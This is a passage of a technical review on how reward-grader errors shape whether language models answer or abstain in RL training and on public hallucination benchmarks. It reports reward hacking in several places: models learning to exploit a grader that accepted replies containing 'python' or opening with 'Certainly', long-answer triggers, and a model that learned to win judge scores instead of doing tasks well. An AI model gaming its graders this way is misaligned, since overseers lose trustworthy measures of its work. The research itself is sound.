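The reference answers made the grading in these runs fairly reliable. The formula suggests that, at a penalty of 1.88, a grader that rejected 10.4% of right answers, like the rule-based checker on MATH-500, would raise the break-even accuracy from 0.65 to 0.73. The model's starting accuracy of 0.70 is between these two values, so with such a grader, answering would at first earn less on average than abstaining, and the outcome would depend on whether the model improved in time.

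Bottman and Oblomkov studied this race between improvement and collapse in a separate experiment with logic puzzles. The model could answer that a statement followed from the given rules, which earned a small reward without being checked, or it could answer that the statement did not follow and show its work, which earned a larger reward if a checker accepted the work. On puzzles where the statement did not follow, the unchecked answer was a bluff that earned a guaranteed reward, like the credit for "I don't know". In a control, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate. The lottery is a grader with α + β = 1, because it accepts right and wrong work equally often.

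Both graders initially gave the model the same average reward. When the average reward for an attempt started at 95% of the reward for bluffing, all four checker runs declined and then recovered, ending with honest attempts on 68–85% of the puzzles, while all four lottery runs ended up bluffing. When attempts started with a higher average reward than bluffing, both lottery runs kept attempting. The acceptance rate therefore set the initial incentive, as in the formula, but when that incentive favored bluffing, the model recovered only if the grader rewarded it for getting better. The formula for p* omits this because it treats the model's chance of being right as fixed.

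Bottman and Oblomkov also measured how much training on one puzzle shifted the model's choice on another. Before training, an update on a puzzle where the statement followed shifted the choice on puzzles where it didn't follow about as much as an update on a puzzle of the second kind did (a ratio of 1.03). Given this overlap, the model unsurprisingly changed its policy on all the puzzles together.

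### Injected errors without an abstention option

Other researchers have added errors to a reliable grader and trained models that had to answer every question. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random errors in these experiments mostly slowed learning. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions.

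Rad and colleagues found in experiments on programming tasks that the direction of the errors also matters. They compared two graders with J = 0.3, so both distinguished right from wrong programs equally well. The final score was 16.0 with mostly false rejections and 14.6 with mostly false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Cai and colleagues found that errors could also harm abilities outside the training task. With uncorrected errors, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on a test of school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

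Systematic errors did the most harm when a model could learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles with a grader that also accepted any reply containing the word "python". *Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean reward. When the grader instead accepted any reply that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the model gained too little from using it.

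Yue and Vance's lenient judges did less damage than the "python" grader partly because the wrong answers they accepted had no feature in common. "15 June" might earn the point on one question but not on the next. When Yue and Vance instead built a grader that usually accepted wrong answers of five words or more, long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs.

False rejections have a different effect when the model can abstain. Suppose a grader rejects every right answer in some category. Without an abstention option, every reply to those questions earns 0, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. *Checking the Checkers* reports that learning did stall when false rejections covered a whole domain. If "I don't know" earns 0.5, it becomes the best reply in the group, and training teaches the model to abstain. Experiments without abstention may therefore understate the harm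 of systematic false rejections.

### Model size, answer length and repeated runs

All the experiments with abstention used small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Yue and Vance repeated their main measurements in 446 runs with three smaller students, and the judges' rejections carried over to new questions more weakly than with Llama and Qwen. That gives no reason to expect the problem to vanish in larger models, but the range of sizes is too narrow to support a trend. A larger model might distinguish former states from other countries more sharply, and it might also learn more precisely which answers its judge rejects and so lose less of the category.

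The replies were short too. Yue and Vance looked for a similar pattern in open-ended requests by having two judges score replies to 1,200 harmless requests in ten categories. The rejections didn't concentrate in any category, so a student would have had no pattern to learn, and Yue and Vance trained no models. In PopQA, by contrast, 142 of the 750 training questions had the form "What is the capital of X?", which probably made the category easy for a student to learn. Che and colleagues likewise had their models choose between answering and refusing at a fixed point, and have not tested free-form refusals.

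Most settings had only a few runs, and results could vary widely between them. Yue and Vance used two to six runs for most combinations of grader and student. With the Qwen3.5 judge at its key-matched cut, Llama refused 42% of the former-state capitals on average, but single runs ranged from 10% to 68%, so the average is a rough guide at best. The hand-edited verdicts give much firmer evidence, because the results with all twelve answers accepted were far apart from the results with all twelve rejected. Bottman and Oblomkov had only one run at each of the two penalties closest to the break-even value.

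The penalty for drifting from the original model also matters. Yue and Vance set it fairly high in their main experiments. In eight TriviaQA runs without it, the students abstained on fewer than 2% of questions. In two of those runs, which trained Llama with the lenient Qwen3.5 judge, the share of new questions it answered correctly fell from 75% to 39%. The finding that students keep their knowledge while learning to refuse is therefore limited to training that keeps them close to the original model.

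## Training runs with ordinary graders

Most developers use whatever grader they have and never measure its error rates. Training studies that use such graders can show whether a model moved toward answering or abstaining, but they rarely show how much of the change came from the grader. The grader's effect is clearest in *TruthRL*, where Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced a model judge with a rule-based checker. The model trained with the judge answered about three questions in four, and the one trained with the checker answered almost none.

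### Two rewards, one judge

Wei and colleagues trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with up to 50 retrieved web pages for each question. Their ternary reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so the intended threshold t was 0.5. Their binary reward gave −1 to abstentions as well as wrong answers, which made t zero. They used Llama-3.3-70B as the judge to compare each answer with a reference, and report no error rates for it.

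| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, binary | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ternary | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 49.0% | 38.4% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary | 53.7% | 45.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary | 50.4% | 17.3% | 32.3% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts for any grader. Compared with the binary version, the Llama model trained with the ternary reward gave 20.1 fewer wrong answers and 3.7 fewer right ones per 100 questions, so about 84% of the answers it no longer gave were wrong. It lost more right answers on unfamiliar tests. Averaged over CRAG and three tests that were not used in training, right answers fell by 7.8 points and wrong ones by 28.9.

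On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the ternary model abstained 84.5% of the time and answered wrongly the other 15.5%. When the model has almost no chance of being right, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering as long as the judge's false-acceptance rate α is below 0.5. The wrong answers could come from false acceptances on particular questions or from the model misjudging what it knows, and the results don't show which.

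### Replacing the judge with a rule-based checker

Wei and colleagues report a truthfulness score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the model judge, the Llama model scored 37.2 and answered 19.4% of questions wrong. With a simple rule-based checker instead, it scored −3.6 and answered 3.6% wrong. These figures imply that the model gave almost no right answers and abstained on about 96% of questions.

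False rejections could produce this result. If the checker accepted no wrong answers and its false-rejection rate β was at least one half, abstaining was the best reply to every question.

A much smaller β could also have started a collapse. Before training, the model was right on 52.9% of the questions it attempted, so with a perfect grader, answering would have been only slightly better than abstaining on average. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, a checker that rejected 6% of right answers would have made abstaining better. Even at the 60% accuracy the model reached with the binary reward, a β above 17% would have made answering everything worse than abstaining on everything. The rule-based checkers in the mathematics audits rejected 14% of right answers on average, and matching against the NQ-open answer key rejected more than a third.

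CRAG's reference answers also seem hard to match by rule. One question is how many times the singer Lizzo has won a particular Grammy. The reference is a full sentence saying that she has never won it but has been nominated twice. The model answered "0", and the judge accepted it. A text-matching checker would probably have rejected it.

If the model had responded selectively to false rejections, it would have kept giving some right answers in a form the checker could match. It kept almost none, which looks more like the collapses in Yue and Vance's runs with the NQ-open key. But Wei and colleagues didn't measure the checker's β, and they report no repeat runs with it. In Yue and Vance's experiment, the same key caused total refusal in four of six runs, so a single run is weak evidence of how often a grader has this effect. The evidence for the model judge is stronger, because Wei and colleagues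 trained six models with it, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and none collapsed. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, was initially right on slightly under half of its attempts.

Near-total abstention can also occur without false rejections. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, where the grader only compared letters. They gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know". Before training, Granite-3.3-2B was right on 48% of its attempts and Qwen-3-4B on 71%.

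| Reward for abstaining | Intended threshold t | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention jumped once the threshold passed its average accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above the threshold in every row, and it kept answering most questions. This pattern matches the average-accuracy rule from the controlled experiments, although the test set had only about 100 questions. The rule failed in another set of runs, in which Granite was first fine-tuned to abstain on questions it had got wrong. It then abstained on only 5% of questions with a reward of 0.1, where the rule allows a collapse.

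Wei and colleagues used the same starting model and the same reward with both graders, so the questions' difficulty alone can't explain the difference in results. But that model started close to the break-even point, where a small change in the grader, or chance, could decide the outcome. Changing the grader might have much less effect on a model that was right 80% of the time.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

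Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstention while keeping the model judge. The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Intended threshold t | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose, as expected. If the model applied each threshold exactly, the answers it stopped giving between the second and third rows would have had a 50–75% chance of being right. About 63% of them were right, which is within that range. Between the first and second rows, the expected range is 25–50%, but only about 13% were right. This could be because a slightly lenient judge lowered the thresholds, because the model overestimated its chances of being right, or because of ordinary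 variation between runs.

The changes are also fairly small given how far the threshold moved. This is probably partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel out the size of the reward.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but this depends on their truthfulness score, which also counts an abstention as 0. If the score gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would outscore the neutral model, 51.6 to 49.2. The model trained with −0.5 scores lower than the neutral model, 23.1 to 25.2, even when the score deducts half a point for each abstention.

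### When the judge grades the abstention

A strict judge can also discourage abstention if it grades the explanation that comes with "I don't know". Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used this kind of reward in *Abstain-R1* to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, about 30% of which lacked information needed to solve them. The model had to recognise these problems, abstain and explain what was missing.

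A symbolic checker graded the answers to solvable problems. A right answer received a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. On unsolvable problems, an abstention received 0.3, plus another 0.7 if a small judge model graded the explanation as matching a reference.

Liang and colleagues compared the small judge with a stronger one, o4-mini, on 174 explanations from the same collection of problems. The small judge rejected 94 of the 153 explanations that o4-mini accepted, and accepted 2 of the 21 that o4-mini rejected. Treating o4-mini as correct gives a β of 0.61 and an α of about 0.10. On a broader test covering eight subjects, β was 0.23 and α was 0.35, so the judge was strict mainly on the kind of problem used in training. People didn't label the explanations, so these rates only measure how often the two models disagreed.

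The usual formula for the effective threshold doesn't apply here, but the incentive is easy to work out. Let q be the probability that a problem is unsolvable, a the chance of earning the point by answering if it is solvable, and c the chance that the judge accepts the explanation. Abstaining pays when

q(0.3 + 0.7c) − (1 − q) > (1 − q)a,

which means when q is above (1 + a)/(1.3 + a + 0.7c).

Suppose a is 0.7. O4-mini accepted 88% of the 174 explanations. At that rate, the model should abstain when it is more than 65% sure that the problem is unsolvable. The small judge accepted 35%, which raises the threshold to 76%. False rejections by the symbolic checker would lower the threshold slightly. If the checker rejected one right answer in seven, a would fall to 0.6 and the threshold with the small judge would fall from 76% to 75%.

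Reinforcement learning still increased abstention in a model that Liang and colleagues had already fine-tuned to abstain. On their test, the abstention rate rose from 51.9% to 68.1% on unanswerable questions and from 17.3% to 20.4% on answerable ones. The 0.3 reward for abstaining didn't depend on the judge, which may explain why the judge's strictness did no obvious damage. Liang and colleagues did not train a model with o4-mini as the judge, so the effect of the strictness on abstention remains unmeasured.

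The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions had a much clearer effect. Removing it raised abstention on those questions from 20.4% to 36.2% and lowered accuracy on them from 57.2% to 46.1%.

### Search agents that learned to refuse

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. The judge, GPT-oss-120b, compared the model's answers with lists of reference answers. The paper does not report the judge's error rates.

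A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and an abstention earned a fixed credit, so that credit was also the intended threshold for answering. Some runs started from the original model and others from a version fine-tuned on 5,000 successful searches by GPT-oss-120b. The table gives averages over three tests, with gaps where there was no run.

| Credit for abstaining | Abstained, original model | Abstained, fine-tuned model | Right when answering, fine-tuned model |
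|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | | |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | | |
| 0.2 | 92% | 24% | 65% |
| 0.4 | | 34% | 71% |
| 0.6 | | 42% | 75% |
| 0.8 | | 44% | 75% |

The original model reached 49% accuracy when abstaining earned nothing. A credit of 0.05 for abstaining should have made little difference, since an average answer would earn about ten times as much. False rejections can't plausibly explain the collapse, because the grader would have to reject about 90% of correct answers (β ≈ 0.9).

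The more likely cause is that the model had not yet learned to search at the start of training, so most groups of replies would contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. If six replies out of eight are wrong and two are abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of about 1.7 after dividing by the standard deviation, whether the credit is 0.05 or 0.5. The model would therefore have learned to refuse before it could search well, leaving it few answers to learn from. Zhang and colleagues had also removed the penalty for drifting from the original model. They attribute the collapse to refusing being easier than a long search, which fits this explanation.

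The fine-tuned model could already search, and it abstained steadily more often as the credit for abstaining rose. But at a credit of 0.8, it still answered 56% of questions and got only 75% of those right, so it would have scored slightly higher by abstaining on every question.

Zhang and colleagues' own method sets the credit for abstaining separately for each question. They estimate the chance p that a model trained without abstention answers the question correctly, and set the credit to 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. During training, they also lower the credit when the model abstains more often than expected and raise it when the model abstains less. With γ at 0.2, the fine-tuned model abstained on 19% of questions. It answered 53% of all questions correctly, compared with 55% in the run where abstaining earned nothing, and 66% of its attempts were right, compared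 with 56%.

In this method, judge errors can affect both the reward and the estimate of p. Ignoring the adjustment during training, answering breaks even when the chance of acceptance, q, satisfies q = 1 − q^γ. For γ = 0.2, q is about 0.245, so a judge that accepted more than a quarter of wrong answers would remove the incentive to abstain. The judge here had the references, so its rate of accepting wrong answers, α, was probably well below that.

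### False acceptances that grow during training

A fixed pair of error rates describes a judge only at the start of training. As the model learns, it produces more of whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers, so the judge can accept a larger share of the wrong answers even though it hasn't changed.

Zhou separated this effect from real improvement. If A is the model's true accuracy, the accuracy that the judge reports is too high by

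(1 − A)α − Aβ.

The first term is the credit for falsely accepted wrong answers, and the second is the credit lost on falsely rejected right answers. In the runs where a model learned school mathematics from its own grading of its answers, reported accuracy rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. As α rose, the first term grew from 0.51 to more than 0.7, and the second stayed below 0.01.

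Several controls support the conclusion that the judge's reward caused the rise. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the right answer, the gap between reported and true accuracy hardly moved, and true accuracy rose by about 3 points. Judges not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often after it. A larger model from the same family accepted 57% of the wrong answers produced before training and 77% of those produced afterward.

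The gap can't exceed 1 − A, because only wrong answers can be falsely accepted, so it has the most room to grow when accuracy is low. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning. With written reasoning, accuracy was 84% before training and the gap afterward was only 0.09. Lower accuracy doesn't guarantee growth, however. With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, α rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82 in three of five runs but did not rise in the other two.

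Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict changes the course of training but doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason first with judges that don't. They fine-tuned small judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used them to train other models on open-ended requests. The larger model then scored the results.

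After fine-tuning, both kinds of judge agreed closely with the larger model on a fixed set of replies, but they led to different results in training. With judges that didn't reason, the trained models' scores from their own judge kept rising while their scores from the larger model eventually fell. Bigger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges that had learned from the larger model's written reasoning, both scores rose. But when Liu and colleagues read the replies of one of the high-scoring models, they found that it had learned to get high scores from judges instead of doing the tasks well, so a high score from either kind of judge was poor evidence of better work.

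A judge's agreement with the larger model on fixed replies didn't predict whether models trained with that judge would score highly with the larger model. Two reasoning judges had almost the same agreement, about 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but models trained with one scored highly and models trained with the other did not. These experiments graded general quality and didn't measure abstention on factual questions, so they give no values for α. They suggest that auditing a judge before training does little to predict how reliable it will be once a model is trained with it.

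### What rising false acceptance would do to abstention

Suppose β stays at 0.04, as in Zhou's runs, and α rises during training. The effective threshold then changes as follows.

| α | Threshold at t = 0.5 | Threshold at t = 0.75 | Threshold at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | Always answer | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | Always answer | 0.19 | 0.77 |
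| 0.9 | Always answer | Always answer | Always answer |

The threshold falls slowly at first, then quickly, and reaches zero when α equals t. A higher credit for abstaining delays this but doesn't prevent it if α keeps rising.

Abstention on a question could first rise and then fall during training if the judge comes to accept more wrong answers. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer and gives five wrong answers and three abstentions. An abstention earns 0.5, an accepted answer earns 1, and a rejected answer earns 0. If the judge accepts one wrong answer, the average reward is 0.31. Training then reinforces the abstentions, which are 0.19 above average, but it reinforces the accepted wrong answer much more, because that answer is 0.69 above average. If the judge later accepts four of the five wrong answers, the average rises to 0.69 and training discourages the abstentions, which are now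 below average.

The developer would see rewards rise and abstentions fall, which also happens when a model learns new facts. The developer could distinguish the two cases only by checking against the true answers.

Abstention may also slow the growth of α, because the judge has fewer wrong answers to accept. A model that starts abstaining on hard questions early in training might never learn which wrong answers its judge accepts, as long as it keeps abstaining. Abstention also limits how far the judge can overstate the share of right answers. The overstatement is αW − βR, where R and W are the shares of all questions that the model answers correctly and incorrectly. For Wei and colleagues' ternary model, W was 0.194, so the overstatement could not exceed about 19 points even if the judge accepted every wrong answer. For the binary model, the limit was about 40 points.

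Nobody appears to have tracked α and abstention through the same training run. Zhou's models had no option to abstain, and the studies that rewarded abstention didn't report α at several points in training. Yue and Vance come closest. They found that judges accepted their own students' wrong answers more often than other judges did. But they compared the judges after training, so their results don't show how α changed over time. The lenient judge's original error rates were also enough to explain its students' readiness to answer.

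Wei and colleagues' results allow an indirect check on whether α rose. Two other judges regraded the trained Llama model's replies on CRAG and marked 18.2% and 20.2% of them wrong, against 19.4% for the original judge. If the model had learned wrong answers that only its own judge accepted, the other two should both have found more errors. Zhou's results show that other judges can accept such answers too, so the agreement doesn't rule out a rise in α. But Zhou's judges had no reference answers, and a judge that can compare "15 June" with the true date is less likely to accept a wrong answer.

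## Public tests and released models

Once training is over, grader errors can change how a model ranks on a test but not how it behaves. Suppose two models take a 100-question test that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right. Model B answers 50 and gets 45 right.

| Grader | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
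| Perfect | 20 | 40 |
| α = 0.336, β = 0.162 | 27 | 29 |
| α = 0.40, β = 0.162 | 33 | 29 |

Model A has 40 wrong answers that the judge might accept, and Model B has 5. Each wrong answer the judge accepts scores +1 instead of −1. The example judge in the second row therefore nearly eliminates B's lead, and a slightly more lenient one would put A ahead.

The formula for the effective threshold p* also predicts when the order reverses. Model A gave 50 more answers than Model B and got 15 more right, so its extra answers were right 30% of the time. They raise its judged score only if p* is below 0.30. The example judge has a p* of 0.33, so B scores slightly higher. At α = 0.40, p* falls to 0.23 and A scores higher. The order reverses at an α of about 0.355.

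Some real comparisons are much harder for grader errors to reverse. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini scores 51 points higher when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. Only about 8% of o4-mini's extra answers were right. If these figures are accurate, a grader would need an α above 0.46 to reverse the order.

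### Correcting scores with labelled answers

Lee and colleagues showed at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 that a judge's errors add an average bias of α − (α + β)θ to a model's true accuracy θ, where α is the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers and β is the rate at which it rejects right ones. The bias is positive below the cancellation point, which is 0.675 for the example judge, and negative above it. This judge therefore overstates the accuracy of Model A, which guesses, by accepting 64% of its answers when 60% are right. It understates the accuracy of Model B, which abstains, by accepting only 79% when 90% are right.

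To remove the bias, Lee and colleagues set the share accepted equal to θ plus the bias and solve for θ:

θ = (share accepted − α)/(1 − α − β).

They credit this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. To use it, people label a sample of answers as right or wrong, then estimate α and β by comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels. In the example, the correction recovers the 60% and 90%, and with them the true scores of 20 and 40.

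The labelled sample has to be fairly large. Lee and colleagues give a favourable case in which about 200 labels produce a confidence interval less than 0.1 wide. The judge has an α of 0.3 and accepts 30% of the answers, so the corrected accuracy is about zero and the interval can't extend below zero. For the same judge and a true accuracy of one half, their formula gives an interval about 0.18 wide.

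In the two-model example, suppose people have labelled 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the test is long enough that other sampling error is negligible. Model B's corrected lead of 20 points then has a 95% interval from about 6 to 34. This is enough to conclude that Model B is better, but the size of its lead is still very uncertain.

Developers with a fixed budget for human labels could also drop the judge and estimate accuracy from the labels alone. When α and β are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that the corrected judge can be more precise than this estimate only if both are below about 15%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two replies, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

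The correction works even if the share of right answers differs between the labelled sample and the test, but the judge's α and β must be the same in both. That is doubtful when the labelled answers come from a different model, since judges miss more of the mistakes that stronger models make. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that using one set of error rates for two models can make the worse one look better with high apparent confidence, and reports such a reversal on real MMLU-Pro data.

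In the two-model example, suppose the labels come from Model B's answers and give the usual α of 0.336, but the judge accepts half of Model A's wrong answers. The correction then scores Model A at 46 and Model B at 40. Labeling each model's answers separately would prevent this but cost more.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most direct public measure of guessing, a test of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The prompt tells models that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the intended threshold t is 0.5, although the prompt doesn't state this threshold.

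Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. The remaining questions are those where it abstained or gave a partly correct answer. In the table, "about" marks rates calculated from a model's accuracy and main score.

| Model | Version of the test | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original, late 2025 | About 85% |
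| GPT-5 (high) | Original, late 2025 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | Original, late 2025 | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, late 2025 | About 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Original, 2026 | About 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1, late 2026 | About 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | v1.1, late 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | v1.1, late 2026 | 4% |

The Gemini 3 Pro figure is based on scores in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the Fable 5.1 figure on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The late-2026 figures come from the current one, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Dropping a question that a model answers correctly doesn't affect its hallucination rate, so the two versions should be roughly comparable.

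Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current test with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It ranks first because it answers more questions correctly, even though it guesses instead of abstaining on more than half of the rest. Google's Gemini 4 models almost never guess on the questions they fail to answer correctly. A low guessing rate doesn't require much knowledge. The lowest on the earlier leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that abstained on every question would have placed fourth among the 36 models in Jackson and colleagues' paper.

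The test also counts towards the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. This combination has no fixed threshold. If a model's accuracy is c and its hallucination rate is H, replacing one abstention with an answer raises the index only when the answer's chance of being right is above

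1/(3 − 2c − H).

For a model with an accuracy of 40% and a hallucination rate of 50%, the threshold is 0.59. For Claude Fable 5.2 it is above 1, so replacing an "I don't know" with a *right* answer would slightly lower the index. The right answer raises accuracy, but it also raises the hallucination rate, because the existing wrong answers become a larger share of the questions the model didn't get right. Another of the nine tests, a version of Humanity's Last Exam, gives no credit for abstaining, which favors answering.

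### Checks of the test graders

In AA-Omniscience, a language model grades each answer and is shown the reference answer. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human grading better than GPT-5 and two other models did, but they don't report how closely it agreed or give its α and β. They report that scores barely changed when they repeated the test ten times. This rules out much random noise, but a grader that makes the same mistakes every time would also produce stable scores.

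The grading prompt gives some reason to expect mistakes. It requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, yet one of its examples accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres. It also accepts "100.2 million" when the reference is 100 million, but counts "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference is 28 million. The prompt is clearer on hedged guesses. A reply that admits not knowing and then offers two possible names counts as an abstention, even if one of the names is right, so adding a guess to "I don't know" does not improve the grade.

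Even a few false rejections can distort the hallucination rate of an accurate model. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions, all correctly, and abstains on the rest. If the grader rejects 5% of right answers, its measured hallucination rate is 17% instead of zero. The same grader would give a rate of 1% to a model that answers only 20% of questions, also all correctly.

If the grader's false rejection rate (β) were 5% and it made no false acceptances, Claude Fable 5.2's true hallucination rate would be about 47%, not 57%. If its false acceptance rate (α) were 20% and it made no false rejections, the true rate would be about 63%. Some reference answers may also be faulty, since an automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the original questions, and these would act mostly like false rejections. But β would have to be about 13% to account for all of Fable 5.2's wrong answers. A grader that strict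 should also have rejected many of Gemini 4's right answers. Gemini 4's 4% hallucination rate makes that unlikely unless it gave few right answers, so most of the gap between the two models is probably real.

Kalai and colleagues graded SimpleQA using GPT-4.1 with the standard grading prompt. The closest published check is by Moon, who used the same kind of prompt with a different grader, Qwen3-30B, on two other sets of trivia questions. Moon reports 97.1% agreement with audited labels for Qwen3-30B, 95.4% for gpt-oss-20b and 83.8% for a rule-based grader. In a separate sample of 60 replies on which Qwen3-30B and the rule-based grader disagreed, Qwen3-30B matched the labels 86.7% of the time and the rule-based grader 10.0%. These figures are encouraging for model graders that have a reference answer, but they combine α, β and misread abstentions into one number, and the replies came from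 small open models.

Artificial Analysis uses a model to check whether answers to its version of Humanity's Last Exam are equivalent to the reference answers. The checker's error rates don't seem to be public. False acceptances matter most on a test this hard. If a model answers every question and gets 10% right, a false-acceptance rate (α) of 5% raises its measured accuracy to 14.5%. If it abstained on the questions it would get wrong, its measured accuracy would stay at 10%.

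### Tests that state the penalty

Models taking AA-Omniscience have to work out the penalty for a wrong answer themselves. Kalai and colleagues instead put the scoring rule in the prompt and gave four models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The table gives the average score per question with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The last column gives the scores when each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

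| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and with one exception the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose, but still not enough. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 (thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9), so they would have done better if they had abstained on every question.

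False rejections by the grader, GPT-4.1, could explain part of this. At a penalty of 9, a model that gave only right answers would still score below zero if the false rejection rate β were above 10%. At a penalty of 3, β would have to be above 25%. A rate that high is unlikely for a grader that only has to compare short answers with a reference, so the models were probably overconfident.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 leading models almost never responded to stated penalties for wrong answers. The tests used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 99%, and a model that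 answers everything with 90% accuracy loses about 9 points per question on average.

The two experiments used different kinds of questions as well as different models, so the contrast in their results may be due as much to the questions as to the models. A model may detect that it can't recall a vice president's dates, whereas a chain of reasoning about a mathematics problem nearly always ends in some answer. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner were among the least responsive in Mohamadi and colleagues' tests.

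Moon's results suggest that prompt wording can affect abstention far more than the penalty does. At a stated threshold of 0.75, the 12 small open checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With no scoring rule at all, the same line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. Without the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, and two paraphrases of the rule at 0.75 gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

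Moon also looked for contradictions within individual models. If a model declines a question at one threshold, it shouldn't answer that question at a higher one, provided the threshold doesn't change its confidence. The checkpoints broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one broke it on 40%. All 12 checkpoints scored below zero at a threshold of 0.75, but the larger OLMo 2 32B, which Moon tested separately, scored above zero.

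AA-Omniscience uses one fixed prompt, so these findings suggest that a model's rate on it could partly reflect how the model reacts to that prompt's wording. None of the three experiments included Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 or any other model from late 2026, and newer models may follow a stated penalty more closely.

### Why released models guess

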